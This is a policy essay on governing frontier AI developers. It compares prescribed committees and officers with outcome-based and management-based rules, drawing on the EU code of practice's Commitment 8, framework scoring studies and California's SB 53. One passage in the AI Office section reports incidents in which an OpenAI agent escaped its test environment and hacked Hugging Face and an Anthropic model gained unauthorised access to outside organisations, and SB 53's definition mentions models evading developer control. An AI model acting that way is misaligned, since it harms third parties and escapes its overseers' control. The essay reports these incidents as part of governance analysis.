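# Prescribed governance structures or outcome-based governance requirements for AI developers

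## The two designs and how to compare them

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models that are among the most capable at the time. When someone at one of these companies notices that a new model may be dangerous, the company's response depends largely on who hears of it, who can overrule whom, and who can hold back a release. These arrangements are part of the company's risk governance, which covers who owns, challenges, checks and decides on risk, and how information reaches them.

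A regulator that wants firms to govern risk better can prescribe a structure by naming the committees, officers or reporting lines that every firm must have. Alternatively, it can set an outcome-based requirement, which states the result, here effective risk governance, and lets each firm decide how to achieve it. Regulators in finance, food safety and nuclear power have long faced this choice, and lawmakers now face it with AI.

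### Licences and their conditions

A licence is permission to do something that would otherwise be unlawful. The authority that grants it can attach conditions, which the holder must keep meeting to retain it. Governance conditions apply to the developer's organisation, unlike conditions on a particular model, such as a test it must pass before release. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) includes sound risk governance among the duties that lawmakers might place on frontier developers. Its examples are a central risk function, a risk committee of the board and internal assurance. Assurance is an independent judgement, by internal or external auditors, that risk controls work. The paper counts licences among the tools used before harm occurs. If a licence had governance conditions, a supervisor, which is a public body that examines firms continuously as well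 as punishing breaches, could act on weak arrangements before any accident.

The United States, home of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, has no such licence in law. According to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, suggested one modelled on drug approval in spring 2026, but the technology industry and other parts of the White House pushed back. The Trump administration instead issued Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Lemon's (2026) *Trump's AI Order Is Strategic, Not Merely Deregulatory* describes the order's voluntary scheme, which gives trusted government partners early access to certain frontier models. Under section 3(c), nothing in the order authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting", as NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI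 Oversight* notes.

Within days the government went beyond the text and applied export controls to Anthropic's newest models. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, while the Center for American Progress reports that it forced Fable and Mythos out of public access, and calls the result "de facto licensing". Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion and adds that OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT 5.6 to a small set of American companies at the government's request. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) also used the phrase "de facto licensing" and noted that the administration had still not published its framework. These accounts describe control over who may use a given model. None of them mentions a condition on how the developer governs itself, though outsiders cannot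 rule one out while the framework is unpublished.

Other laws impose duties on developers without requiring them to get permission. The laws in California, New York and Illinois focus on transparency, incident reporting and safety frameworks, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A safety framework is a document in which a developer publishes how it assesses and manages severe risks from its models. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, and report serious incidents. Licence conditions on governance have therefore yet to be drafted for American and European developers. The drafting problem is the same for any law that regulates a developer's internal governance.

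### Means, plans and results

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by the stage of a firm's work at which government intervenes. Technology-based rules apply when the firm acts, and specify the equipment it must use or the steps it must follow. Performance-based rules apply to the output, for instance by limiting workers' exposure to a chemical. To these two familiar types the paper adds management-based regulation, which applies at the planning stage. The firm must study its own hazards and write its own rules for controlling them, and government does not set their content.

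Food safety is a clear example. Under the Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP) system, each plant must identify what could go wrong at every stage of processing, find the points where it can control the hazard, set a limit for each point, monitor it, correct any breach and keep records. The regulations do not specify the limits.

A prescribed structure comes closest to a technology-based rule, because in both the regulator picks the means. The fit is loose, though, because a board committee is part of a firm's management, and Coglianese and Lazer might well class a rule requiring one as a very detailed management-based rule. They recognize that such rules vary in detail. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals requires little more than a "good faith and reasonable effort" to find ways of using less, while a federal rule on chemical accidents lists eight matters that operating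 instructions must cover, from startup to equipment inspections. "Effective risk governance" fits their performance category just as loosely, because performance standards concern a firm's effects on the outside world, such as pollution or injuries, and governance is a condition of the firm itself. Usage in the field also varies, and Schuett and colleagues note that some scholars treat "outcome-based", "performance-based" and "management-based" as near synonyms.

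An example shows how the three forms differ. Suppose lawmakers fear that an engineer will find that a new model can do something dangerous, but the finding will stall before it reaches the people who could stop the release. They could write the licence condition in any of these ways.

| Form | Condition | What a supervisor would inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribed structure | The head of risk reports to a committee of the board. | The appointment, the reporting line, the committee's membership and its minutes |
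| Management-based | The firm must plan how warnings reach the board, and follow the plan. | Whether the plan suits this firm, then the records of actual warnings, compared with the plan |
| Outcome-based | Warnings must reach people able to act on them in time. | Real warnings traced from first notice to decision, interviews with staff, drills with an invented warning |

Under the prescribed structure, inspection is quick and gives a yes-or-no answer. But a committee that meets every quarter may read the report after the model is released, and the firm will still have complied. Under the management-based version, the supervisor has to judge both the quality of the plan and the firm's conduct, and judging the plan requires understanding the firm. Under the outcome-based version, the supervisor has to decide what "in time" meant in each case, so the firm may learn the standard only after the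 event. The supervisor also has to look for warnings that nobody passed on, which tend to leave no record.

### When each form suits

For Coglianese and Lazer, the choice depends on how easily government can measure the output it cares about and how similar firms are to one another and over time. Performance standards are workable when the output is easy to measure. If firms are similar and their technology is stable, government can feasibly find a good method and impose it. When neither condition holds, Coglianese and Lazer see a strong theoretical case for management-based regulation, other things being equal.

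Frontier AI seems to belong in that last category, though for somewhat different reasons than Coglianese and Lazer's own cases. The American workplace rule on chemical accidents covered more than 25,000 facilities, too many for any agency to know individually. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so a regulator could study each one closely and even approve each plan in advance, an option that Coglianese and Lazer consider prohibitive where sites are many and staff are few. The argument from variety is therefore weaker here, and the case depends mostly on the argument from change over time.

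They also explain why the middle version of the example has two halves, a duty to plan and a duty to follow the plan. Let C be what planning costs the firm and M the payoff to the firm from carrying out its plan, which it learns only by planning; E(M) is the payoff it expects beforehand. Left alone, the firm plans if E(M) is greater than C, and carries out the plan if M turns out to be positive. Four situations follow:

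- If both hold, the firm needs no mandate.
- If planning looks unprofitable but the plan would in fact pay, government need only make the firm plan. Massachusetts relied on this: its law on toxic chemicals did not oblige firms to carry out their plans, yet about 80% of surveyed facilities reported doing at least some of what they had planned.
- If the firm would plan anyway but then find the plan too costly, government must enforce the carrying out.
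- If neither holds, it must enforce both. Coglianese and Lazer think this is probably the most common situation.

Requiring firms to act on what their planning reveals, without requiring them to plan, can backfire. Suppose a firm sees a 10% chance that planning will reveal a saving of $1 million. The expected gain from planning, E(M), is $100,000, and the firm will plan if planning costs less than that. Now add a 10% chance that planning will reveal a measure that benefits only the public and that the regulator will force the firm to adopt at a cost of $2 million. E(M) falls to minus $100,000, so the firm is better off not planning. A frontier developer that had to act on every danger it documented, but had no duty to search for dangers, would have the same reason to run fewer tests.

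### Why "outcome" is a difficult word for rare disasters

A performance standard works only if government can measure the output. Coglianese and Lazer know of no simple test for whether chemicals are handled safely, and chemical accidents are already improbable. Both problems apply to catastrophes caused by frontier models, so a developer's clean record proves little about its safety.

Suppose that every developer has the same probability p of causing a disaster in any one year, and that developers and years are independent of each other. The chance of seeing no disaster in ten developer-years (five developers over two years, say) is (1 − p)^10. To find the largest p that still fits a clean record at 95% confidence, set that expression equal to 0.05 and solve for p:

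p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

Developers that each ran a 26% risk of disaster every year would still have a one-in-twenty chance of getting through ten developer-years without one. To bring the upper limit on annual risk below 1%, a supervisor would need about 300 developer-years without a disaster, and to bring it below 0.1%, about 3,000. Even these figures overstate how much a safe record shows, because developers use similar methods, so their failures are unlikely to be independent, and because a safe year with an old model is weak evidence about a new one.

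Supervisors therefore have to judge proxies that they can observe now and that should correlate with the risk. Examples include how long warnings take to reach a decision-maker, how the firm handled near misses, what happened in drills, and how sound a safety case is (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use). Coglianese and Lazer accept proxies that correlate well with the real output, but for rare disasters nobody has the data to check the correlation. Timely warnings, the outcome in the example condition, are a plausible proxy, but a firm could deliver every warning promptly to a board that then released the model anyway.

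Firms can also game requirements that set a measurable result. Schuett and colleagues cite Volkswagen's diesel emissions scandal as an example of firms exploiting rules. The rule in that case was a numerical limit, which the cars met in the laboratory and exceeded on the road.

### The three lines of defence

A regulator that prescribes a structure needs a template, and the most readily available is the three lines of defence. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes the Institute of Internal Auditors' version and identifies who would fill each role at an AI company.

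The first line consists of the people who take risks in their work and must manage them. In an AI company, these are the managers of individual products or the leads of research projects, and above them the executives in charge of technology or research. Schuett advises against dividing final responsibility among several executives because that dilutes it.

Risk managers and the legal and compliance staff form the second line. They advise, monitor and challenge the product and research managers. A chief risk officer would be accountable for the whole process. Schuett would rather not give this work to a company's technical safety, ethics or policy teams, which rarely see risk management as their job.

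Internal auditors, the third line, check the work of both groups and report directly to the board. Outside directors work part-time and depend on what executives tell them, so they need a source of information inside the company that does not answer to management. Schuett wrote in 2022 that internal auditors at big technology companies often neglected AI's risks to society, and that smaller research laboratories usually had no internal audit team.

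The example condition about the head of risk covers only one part of this arrangement, the relationship between the second line and the board. A regulator could prescribe the whole arrangement, or could require that somebody perform each function without fixing the organisation chart. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI roughly follows the second approach.

The model is widely used, but there is little evidence that it reduces risk, which matters for how far a licence should rely on it. In a 2015 survey of internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it, and in a 2021 survey of chief audit executives in Austria, Germany and Switzerland the figure was 88%. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the model reduces risk, only studies of internal audit alone. One of these, a survey of 37 chief audit executives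 at multinational companies in Germany, found that managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of unaudited ones, but the sample was small and the survey measured only perceived risk.

Critics reviewed by Schuett add that risk staff are often too close to the people making profits and may lack the skill to challenge them. Risk staff may also not realise that they see only what the first line chooses to show them. Several layers of checking can create a false sense of security, because each group trusts that another has looked. Schuett still thinks the model is worth adopting, on grounds of plausibility, but expects the result to depend mostly on how a company implements it. If that is right, a rule that requires the three lines to exist secures something less important than good implementation.

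### Starting with principles

Schuett and colleagues frame the choice for frontier AI as one between principles, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", and rules that prescribe or forbid a specific behaviour. They treat the two as ends of a spectrum on which each requirement can sit at a different point. They recommend starting near the principles end, with lawmakers requiring developers to follow high-level principles, having regulators and independent third parties closely monitor how they do so, and urgently building up the regulator's expertise. As good practice emerges and regulators learn, they suggest, the regime should probably move towards rules.

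The argument rests on seven assumptions:

1. Risks from frontier AI are poorly understood and change fast.
2. Many safety practices are still immature, so it is often unclear which behaviour a rule should require.
3. Developers are best placed to improve those practices, since they employ many of the leading researchers and can give them full access to the models.
4. Developers' incentives do not match the public interest.
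5. Regulators have limited expertise and limited access to information.
6. Regulators can judge whether a company's practice is adequate more easily than they can write detailed rules for it.
7. Frontier developers, being few and rich, can live with legal uncertainty.

Schuett and colleagues admit that the fourth of these can favour either design, because a firm with bad incentives may interpret a principle to suit itself or look for loopholes in a rule. The sixth is perhaps the most important, and it is in tension with the fifth, because a regulator short of expertise must still decide whether a developer's approach is good enough. Schuett and colleagues would fill the gap with outside experts, and suggest that some regulators might even work permanently in developers' offices. Coglianese and Lazer's account of American meat inspection suggests that being on site may not be enough. Government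 inspectors were present at every plant under the food safety rules, but they could judge only whether a plant was carrying out its plan, not whether the plan was any good.

The second assumption also looks weaker for governance than for the technical practices Schuett and colleagues mainly consider. They apply their framework to nine practices, including testing models for dangerous capabilities, securing them against theft and monitoring misuse, but none of the nine is a committee or a reporting line. Unlike tests for dangerous capabilities, risk committees and internal auditors are not new, and a legislator can describe them precisely today. There is little evidence on whether they work, and the case for waiting before prescribing them depends more on that than on their novelty.

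Schuett and colleagues write that a more rule-based approach might be preferable if adequate safety measures already exist and policymakers can put them into words, if others, such as academics, can innovate on safety as well as developers can, and if legal certainty is a key aim. In 2024 they did not think this was the case overall, but they considered some requirements ready for rules, notably the categories of information that developers must report. Regulators can also move from rules towards principles. American nuclear regulators did so from the 1990s, after their detailed rules had proved burdensome and had not prevented the accident at Three Mile Island. Schuett and colleagues note that, unlike in AI, nuclear regulators at first knew more than the industry, because the military had developed the technology.

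### Three tests

A regulator can put any governance requirement, in whichever form, to three tests.

**Fit with change.** Does the requirement still bind the right people when a developer reorganises, merges two teams or meets a new kind of risk? If not, how long does it take to amend? Schuett and colleagues expect specific rules to need updating more often than principles. Firms' own plans can also go out of date. When Coglianese and Lazer wrote, officials in the two largest American meat inspection offices thought they might need up to five more years to review all the plans they oversaw. A plant that changed its process would either keep an outdated plan or run for years on one that no official had read.

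**Openness to box-ticking.** Box-ticking means meeting the letter of a requirement in a way that does not reduce risk. Schuett and colleagues associate it with specific rules, but Coglianese and Lazer show how it can also occur in planning. A firm gains little by listing a hazard that inspectors would not otherwise find, especially one that is expensive to fix, yet the firm's own knowledge was supposed to help identify such hazards. Even a demonstration of safety can become paperwork, as it did for Britain's Nimrod aircraft.

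**Verification** is the supervisor's ability to tell, with the staff and access it actually has, whether a firm complies. Specific rules usually make this easier. Early management-based food regulation did poorly here. Food and Drug Administration inspectors visited fish processors once a year and examined one product line, and in about half of the visits that line was not running, so they could only read the paperwork. Three years after the rules took effect, most processors still had plans that did not comply. Private auditors can add to a small agency's resources, but the firm chooses and pays them, which gives them a reason to be lenient, so the agency has to check the auditor as well as the firm.

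## The EU code of practice: functions that must be assigned to someone

European law falls between prescribed governance structures and outcome-based requirements. It lists the jobs that somebody at a frontier developer must do, but mostly lets the company decide who does them.

### A voluntary code under a binding law

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". Article 55 states those duties broadly, and a code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025 describes one way to carry them out. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part, along with a statement by the independent experts who led the nine months of drafting. They assumed that this part would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. But the Act presumes systemic risk whenever training took more than 10^25 floating-point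 operations (arithmetic steps), and the drafters warned that hundreds of models might pass that threshold within a few years.

Signing the code is voluntary. Article 55(2) lets developers "rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance, but *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) explains that only harmonised standards, which are technical standards listed in the EU's Official Journal, create a legal presumption of conformity. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, could therefore still find that a signatory had broken the law.

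Companies that do not sign the code may show compliance by other appropriate methods (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). They still cannot ignore the code, because it informs how the Commission assesses those methods (GovAI, *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*). A regulator drafting licence conditions could copy this arrangement by putting a binding duty in the licence and providing a detailed but optional account of how to meet it.

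### Four responsibilities, five levels

Commitment 8 of the chapter deals with governance. Its first part, Measure 8.1, requires signatories to "clearly define responsibilities" for managing systemic risk at all levels of the organisation. There are four:

- **Oversight** of the company's processes for assessing and reducing risk.
- **Ownership**, which means managing the risks themselves and the response to serious incidents.
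- **Support and monitoring** of those same processes.
- **Assurance** to the board, or to another suitable independent body, about whether the processes are adequate.

The last three match the three lines of defence, with the board's oversight above them. The code's glossary defines "including" as introducing a minimum set, so a signatory may add responsibilities but not drop any of these.

Signatories must then spread the four responsibilities across five levels: the board (or another suitable independent body), the top executives, the operational teams, internal assurance providers such as auditors, and external ones. The allocation need only be "suitable" for the company's structure and complexity. The code includes both kinds of assurance provider only "if available", so a company without internal auditors does not seem to have to hire any.

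The definition of assurance is stricter, however. It calls for "internal and, as appropriate, external assurance", where "as appropriate" qualifies only the external part. Together, the two passages mean that someone inside the company must check the risk process and report to the board, even if it has no audit department.

The glossary also limits what "as appropriate" allows by defining "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or mitigating systemic risk. A developer that went without external assurance would have to justify that choice on grounds of risk, not just cost or convenience, and the AI Office could disagree.

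If an engineer finds that a new model can do something dangerous, then under Measure 8.1 an executive owns that risk, someone else monitors how the executive handles it, and the board has its own source of information about whether the process works. The measure does not specify how quickly the finding must be passed on or which of these people can stop the release.

### Where committees and officers come in

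Measure 8.1 then describes a structure in more detail. A signatory that adopts all of it is presumed to have fulfilled the measure. This is the closest the code comes to prescribing committees and officers.

| Responsibility | What earns the presumption | Titles given only as examples |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A specific committee of the board, or one or more suitable independent bodies | Risk committee, audit committee |
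| Ownership | Top executives who also run the activities that create the risk, with operational managers responsible under them | Head of Research, Head of Product |
| Support and monitoring | At least one top executive who runs none of those activities | Chief Risk Officer; Vice President, Safety & Security Framework |
| Assurance | A relevant party, with an internal audit function "or equivalent" and external assurance as appropriate | Chief Audit Executive, Head of Internal Audit, a sub-committee |

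None of the titles is compulsory. The firmest wording concerns the executive in charge of support and monitoring, who "must not also be responsible for" core business activities that may produce systemic risk, such as research and product development. Even this rule applies only to companies that want the presumption, and they need to follow the list only "as appropriate for the systemic risks stemming from their models".

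Small and medium-sized companies have lighter requirements. One board member can take on oversight, and the board can provide assurance by periodically assessing the risk process. These companies still need an executive for support and monitoring, but the provision for that executive does not repeat the ban on running research or products. The lighter requirements depend on company size, so they could apply to a small company that trains a dangerous model.

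Most signatories will probably adopt the optional structure, because a company that follows it has little to explain. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) may give them more reason to do so. The report discusses how to interpret Commitment 8 and concentrates on Measure 8.1, which it finds most in need of clarification. It interprets the measure based on its wording, context and purpose, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries, and uses this analysis to develop recommendations and a detailed checklist.

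That is roughly the path from principles to rules that Schuett and colleagues proposed, although they wanted good practice to emerge first. A checklist also makes box-ticking easier if it mainly covers whether posts exist. A company can meet a requirement to have a risk officer the day it appoints one, before anyone knows whether the officer can delay a release.

### Resources and risk culture

Measure 8.2 requires the company's management bodies to oversee the allocation of resources to everyone with a responsibility under Measure 8.1. Otherwise, a company could appoint a risk officer without providing staff or data. The resources must include people, money, access to information and knowledge, and computing power. Teams testing large models need computing power and compete for the same chips as researchers and product teams. The code sets no minimum for any of the four resources, but the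 amounts must be appropriate to the risk, so a supervisor would have to judge whether, say, six testers are enough for a given model.

Measure 8.3 requires signatories to promote a healthy risk culture, and to take appropriate measures so that the people responsible take a "reasoned and balanced approach" to risk. It offers seven indicators, all of them examples:

1. Leaders set the tone, for instance by explaining the company's safety framework to staff.
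2. Staff can communicate clearly about decisions on risk and challenge them.
3. Incentives and independence discourage staff from taking excessive risks and encourage unbiased assessments.
4. Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know the channels for doing so and understand the framework.
5. Staff actively use internal reporting channels, and the company acts appropriately on the reports.
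6. The company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year.
7. The company does not retaliate against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks that they reasonably believe to be true.

An inspector could check the annual whistleblowing reminder in a minute, but it reveals little. The survey and the use of reporting channels are much closer to an outcome-based requirement because they concern what staff believe and do, though they are harder to interpret. A rise in internal reports may mean that staff trust the channel or that the company has more problems. Managers who know a supervisor will read the survey also have a reason to coach their teams.

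### Equal or better results by other means

A developer may think it can govern risk well without anything like the structure in the table. Under Recital 6, in the chapter's preamble, developers who show that a different approach is more efficient and makes their models at least as safe or secure should have their innovations recognized as advancing the state of the art and considered for wider adoption.

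The recital comes closest in the chapter to a purely outcome-based rule, but it offers less than it first appears to. A developer's approach must be more efficient as well as equally safe, and recognition under the recital is not a finding that the developer has complied. The developer must also demonstrate the outcome, which for rare disasters means relying on proxies, such as how quickly mock warnings reached the board during drills.

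A developer with an unusual structure has a better argument in Measure 8.1 itself. The listed structure only creates a presumption, so the developer can try to show that it has assigned all four responsibilities in another way. Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep track of their key decisions on systemic risk and their reasons for relying on a particular best practice or "more innovative" process, and to provide both to the AI Office on request. A company that departs from the listed structure therefore has to explain its choice. This seems sensible, because the company knows its own organisation and the AI Office has to study only the exceptions closely.

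### Twelve frameworks, scored

The safety framework that signatories adopt under the code must describe how they allocate responsibilities. Many developers had already published frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares twelve of these frameworks with practice in older high-risk industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance.

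The researchers used 65 criteria in four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing them. They scored each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100%, with 50% for a moderately detailed commitment that left important gaps. Commitments worded as "we may consider" scored lower than those worded as "we will". One researcher scored the governance criteria for all twelve companies, then two others reviewed the scores for consistency. The totals were weighted averages.

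Governance totals ranged from 7% for Cohere to 49% for Anthropic, with a median of 20%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling", the total for an imaginary company that combined the best-scoring provision for each criterion. The governance ceiling was 75%, which is 55 percentage points above the median, the widest gap in the four areas. One explanation they offer is that developers can borrow governance practices from other industries, whereas some methods of analysing AI risk do not exist yet.

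Stelling and colleagues did not match their criteria to the code. The table does so approximately for five of them.

| Responsibility in the code | Nearest criterion | Highest score | Other companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Board risk committee | OpenAI and Naver, 90% | Anthropic 25%, nine at 10% or less |
| Ownership | Named risk owners | Microsoft, 75% | NVIDIA and Anthropic 50%, nine at 25% or less |
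| Support and monitoring | Executive risk officer | Anthropic, 75% | Cohere, G42 and Microsoft 25%, eight at 0% |
| Support and monitoring | Central risk function | NVIDIA, 50% | Naver 25%, Magic 10%, nine at 0% |
| Assurance | Internal audit | Microsoft, 50% | G42 and Anthropic 25%, Google DeepMind and xAI 10%, seven at 0% |

Another criterion was whether a company had a risk committee of managers, below the board. Only G42, a technology company, had a formal one. It scored 90%, and the median score was 0%. G42 also scored highest on external audit, for committing to annual audits of its compliance. The paper discloses that SaferAI, which produced the assessment, had helped write G42's framework. The companies scored much higher on describing how they decide whether to proceed with a model, with ten of the twelve scoring at least 50%.

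### What a low score means

These scores measure what a company has committed to in one document. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company with strong internal practices may describe them poorly, and another may ignore its own commitments. xAI, for example, committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without the usual report on them. The scores also measure only whether a commitment is present, not its quality. Naver earned 90% for oversight because its framework gives final decisions to the board or a risk management committee. That provision doesn't show how often the committee meets or whether it has ever refused anything.

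The scores also depend on which documents were assessed. Microsoft received the highest mark for internal audit because its framework mentions that the company's general internal audit covers it. Other large companies may have internal auditors whom their AI frameworks don't mention, although Schuett found that such auditors often neglected AI's risks to society, which is a reason not to assume that they cover those risks. The assessment also left out the separate compliance framework that Anthropic published in December 2025, and it predates the February 2026 revision of Anthropic's main policy. The code requires signatories to publish only a summary of their framework, and only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, so the AI Office may hold descriptions that outside researchers have never seen.

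A low score can indicate weak governance or only a different structure, depending on the criterion. Commitment 8 does not require a risk committee of managers, so a company could comply with it fully and still score 0% on that criterion. By contrast, OpenAI and G42 both received 50% on the ability to challenge management, although OpenAI relies on an advisory group and G42 on its committee of managers. A score of 0% on a function, such as internal checking of risk controls, is more worrying than 0% on a particular committee, because no other arrangement in the document makes up for the missing function.

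The peer ceiling needs similar care because it describes a hypothetical company that combines the best committees, officers and auditors found across all its peers. Nobody knows whether such a company would be safer than one with fewer bodies and more clearly divided responsibilities.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves training and deployment decisions and also oversees how the company carries out its policy. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the post belongs with those who take risks or with those who challenge them. The code would require a signatory seeking the presumption to settle that question, because the executive responsible for monitoring may not also run research or products.

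### What the AI Office can check

The Commission's powers to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. The AI Office can demand documents and information under Article 91, evaluate models under Article 92, require corrective measures under Article 93 and impose fines under Article 101, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In September a spokesman said that the Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases (quoted from the news agency AFP in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

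These powers suit some parts of the code better than others. A good evaluation under Article 92 can show that a model helps with a cyberattack, whatever the developer's documents say, but not how much influence the risk officer has over the head of research. For Commitment 8, the AI Office depends mainly on what it can obtain under Article 91, such as the framework, the records of key decisions and the reasons for unusual choices. Signatories need not keep those records in one place and may compile them when the office asks, so a careful supervisor would also want the original messages and minutes.

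The AI Office began using its powers quickly. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers. Developers with systemic-risk models received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that the requests went to more than thirty companies, with one set of questions about safety and another about copyright and transparency.

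OpenAI and Anthropic also received requests about two incidents that summer. Citing Euronews, Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and that an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office had decided that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said its questions covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. She did not mention the allocation of responsibilities. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents.

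Incidents like these are nevertheless the best available test of Commitment 8, because in each one a supervisor can trace a real warning from the first person who noticed it to the person who acted. The code asks signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. Yicai reported that Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from "a corporate blog post".

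The AI Office has since opened other sources of information. Mätzler lists a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build on others' models. The code's drafters had asked for a dedicated whistleblower channel because they saw gaps in existing legal protection. An employee can now tell the AI Office directly that a risk committee never met, a fact that a request for documents is unlikely to reveal.

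Hungary has proposed going further by placing EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories, according to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026). These officials could follow a warning through a company and notice if it stalled, which would address the main weakness of verifying compliance through documents. But American meat inspectors also worked on site and still could not judge the plans they oversaw, and officials who work beside a company's staff every day may come to share their outlook.

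Staffing is the other obstacle. Putting a team of five at each of 5 to 15 companies would take 25 to 75 people. In 2025 the drafters recommended that the AI Office's whole safety unit grow to 100, and warned that nobody there had the job of following developments at the frontier. InternetUA's *Євросоюз хоче суворіших правил для штучного інтелекту* (2026) summarises a later interview in which Virkkunen acknowledged that some models are now so powerful that they are increasingly difficult to evaluate.

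### Who decides what counts as safe

Martino Lena thinks that access alone will not be enough, because the AI Office enforces the rules using definitions it has little power over. Developers decide what "safe" means, which evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing. These choices shape the result, but developers do not have to disclose them as choices. Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make them visible without dictating how developers should decide.

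The code partly addresses this criticism. Signatories must describe and justify the criteria by which they accept a risk, and must keep track of key decisions for the AI Office. The office can therefore demand reasons, but it has no common standard for comparing them. GovAI finds the same problem in assessments of biological risk, where methods, baselines and reporting formats differ between developers. It also finds limited visibility into how developers monitor, escalate and respond to worrying findings, which is the work that Commitment 8 assigns.

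The glossary makes the problem worse in one respect. It defines "best practice" as whatever developers of these models accept as the best way to assess and mitigate systemic risk, so the standard could fall if they all became less careful. This is a realistic concern, since Stelling and colleagues found clauses in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks that allow the company to judge its safeguards relative to what competitors do.

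The code's case for flexibility is that AI is changing quickly. Recital 6 describes finding the most effective safety methods as "an evolving challenge", and recital 9 calls for the chapter to be interpreted according to its purpose so that it stays relevant as AI develops. The main protection against a decline in standards is recital 1, under which appropriate measures will often have to match at least the state of the art. The glossary defines this as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice. The duty should therefore become stricter as knowledge improves, without any amendment, and independent researchers can help to raise the standard. This works only if the AI Office knows the state of the art well enough to tell a developer that it has fallen behind.

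The drafters asked the Commission to review the text regularly, perhaps every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. A frontier developer may reorganise several times between reviews. The four responsibilities should need revising less often than the details of which executive or committee holds them, so a licence could keep those details in guidance that the supervisor can revise more quickly.

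## California, New York and Illinois: firms held to governance they design themselves

California's frontier AI law leaves more to developers than the EU code does. It requires each large developer to publish a description of its own governance practices and follow it, but does not list responsibilities that someone in the company must hold. New York and Illinois have since enacted laws on the same pattern, and Illinois also requires an annual audit.

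### What SB 53 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the full text. The act's main duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. That term covers incidents in which a model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or by evading its developer's control.

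The framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten matters. They include the thresholds at which it considers a model's capabilities dangerous, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased models and its response to serious incidents. The ninth is the one devoted to governance:

> "Instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes."

"These processes" refers to the other matters on the list. The act neither defines internal governance practices nor gives examples, so it has no equivalent of the EU code's table of committees and officers.

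The state enforces the framework by holding the company to its own words:

1. The company publishes its framework and reviews it at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.
2. When it releases a new model, it publishes a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under the framework.
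3. It sends California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using its models internally, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule.
4. If it breaks its framework, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about following it, the Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

Breaking a framework and misreporting compliance with it are separate violations. Suppose a company's framework requires the risk officer to review every model before release. If the company releases a model without the review, it has broken its framework. If it then states in its report on the model that the officer did the review, it has also made a false statement. The act excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, so a company that had good reason to believe the review took place would have a defence for the false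 statement but not for breaking its framework.

### A plan with no minimum content

SB 53 is what Coglianese and Lazer call management-based regulation, because it requires developers to plan and to carry out their plans. It does not prescribe a structure, so a developer can satisfy the governance clause with a risk committee, a single officer or a new arrangement. It is also not fully outcome-based, because a company only has to describe how it approaches the stated aim, "to ensure implementation", and no provision requires its governance to be effective. The Legislature noted in its findings that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but it did not make due care a duty.

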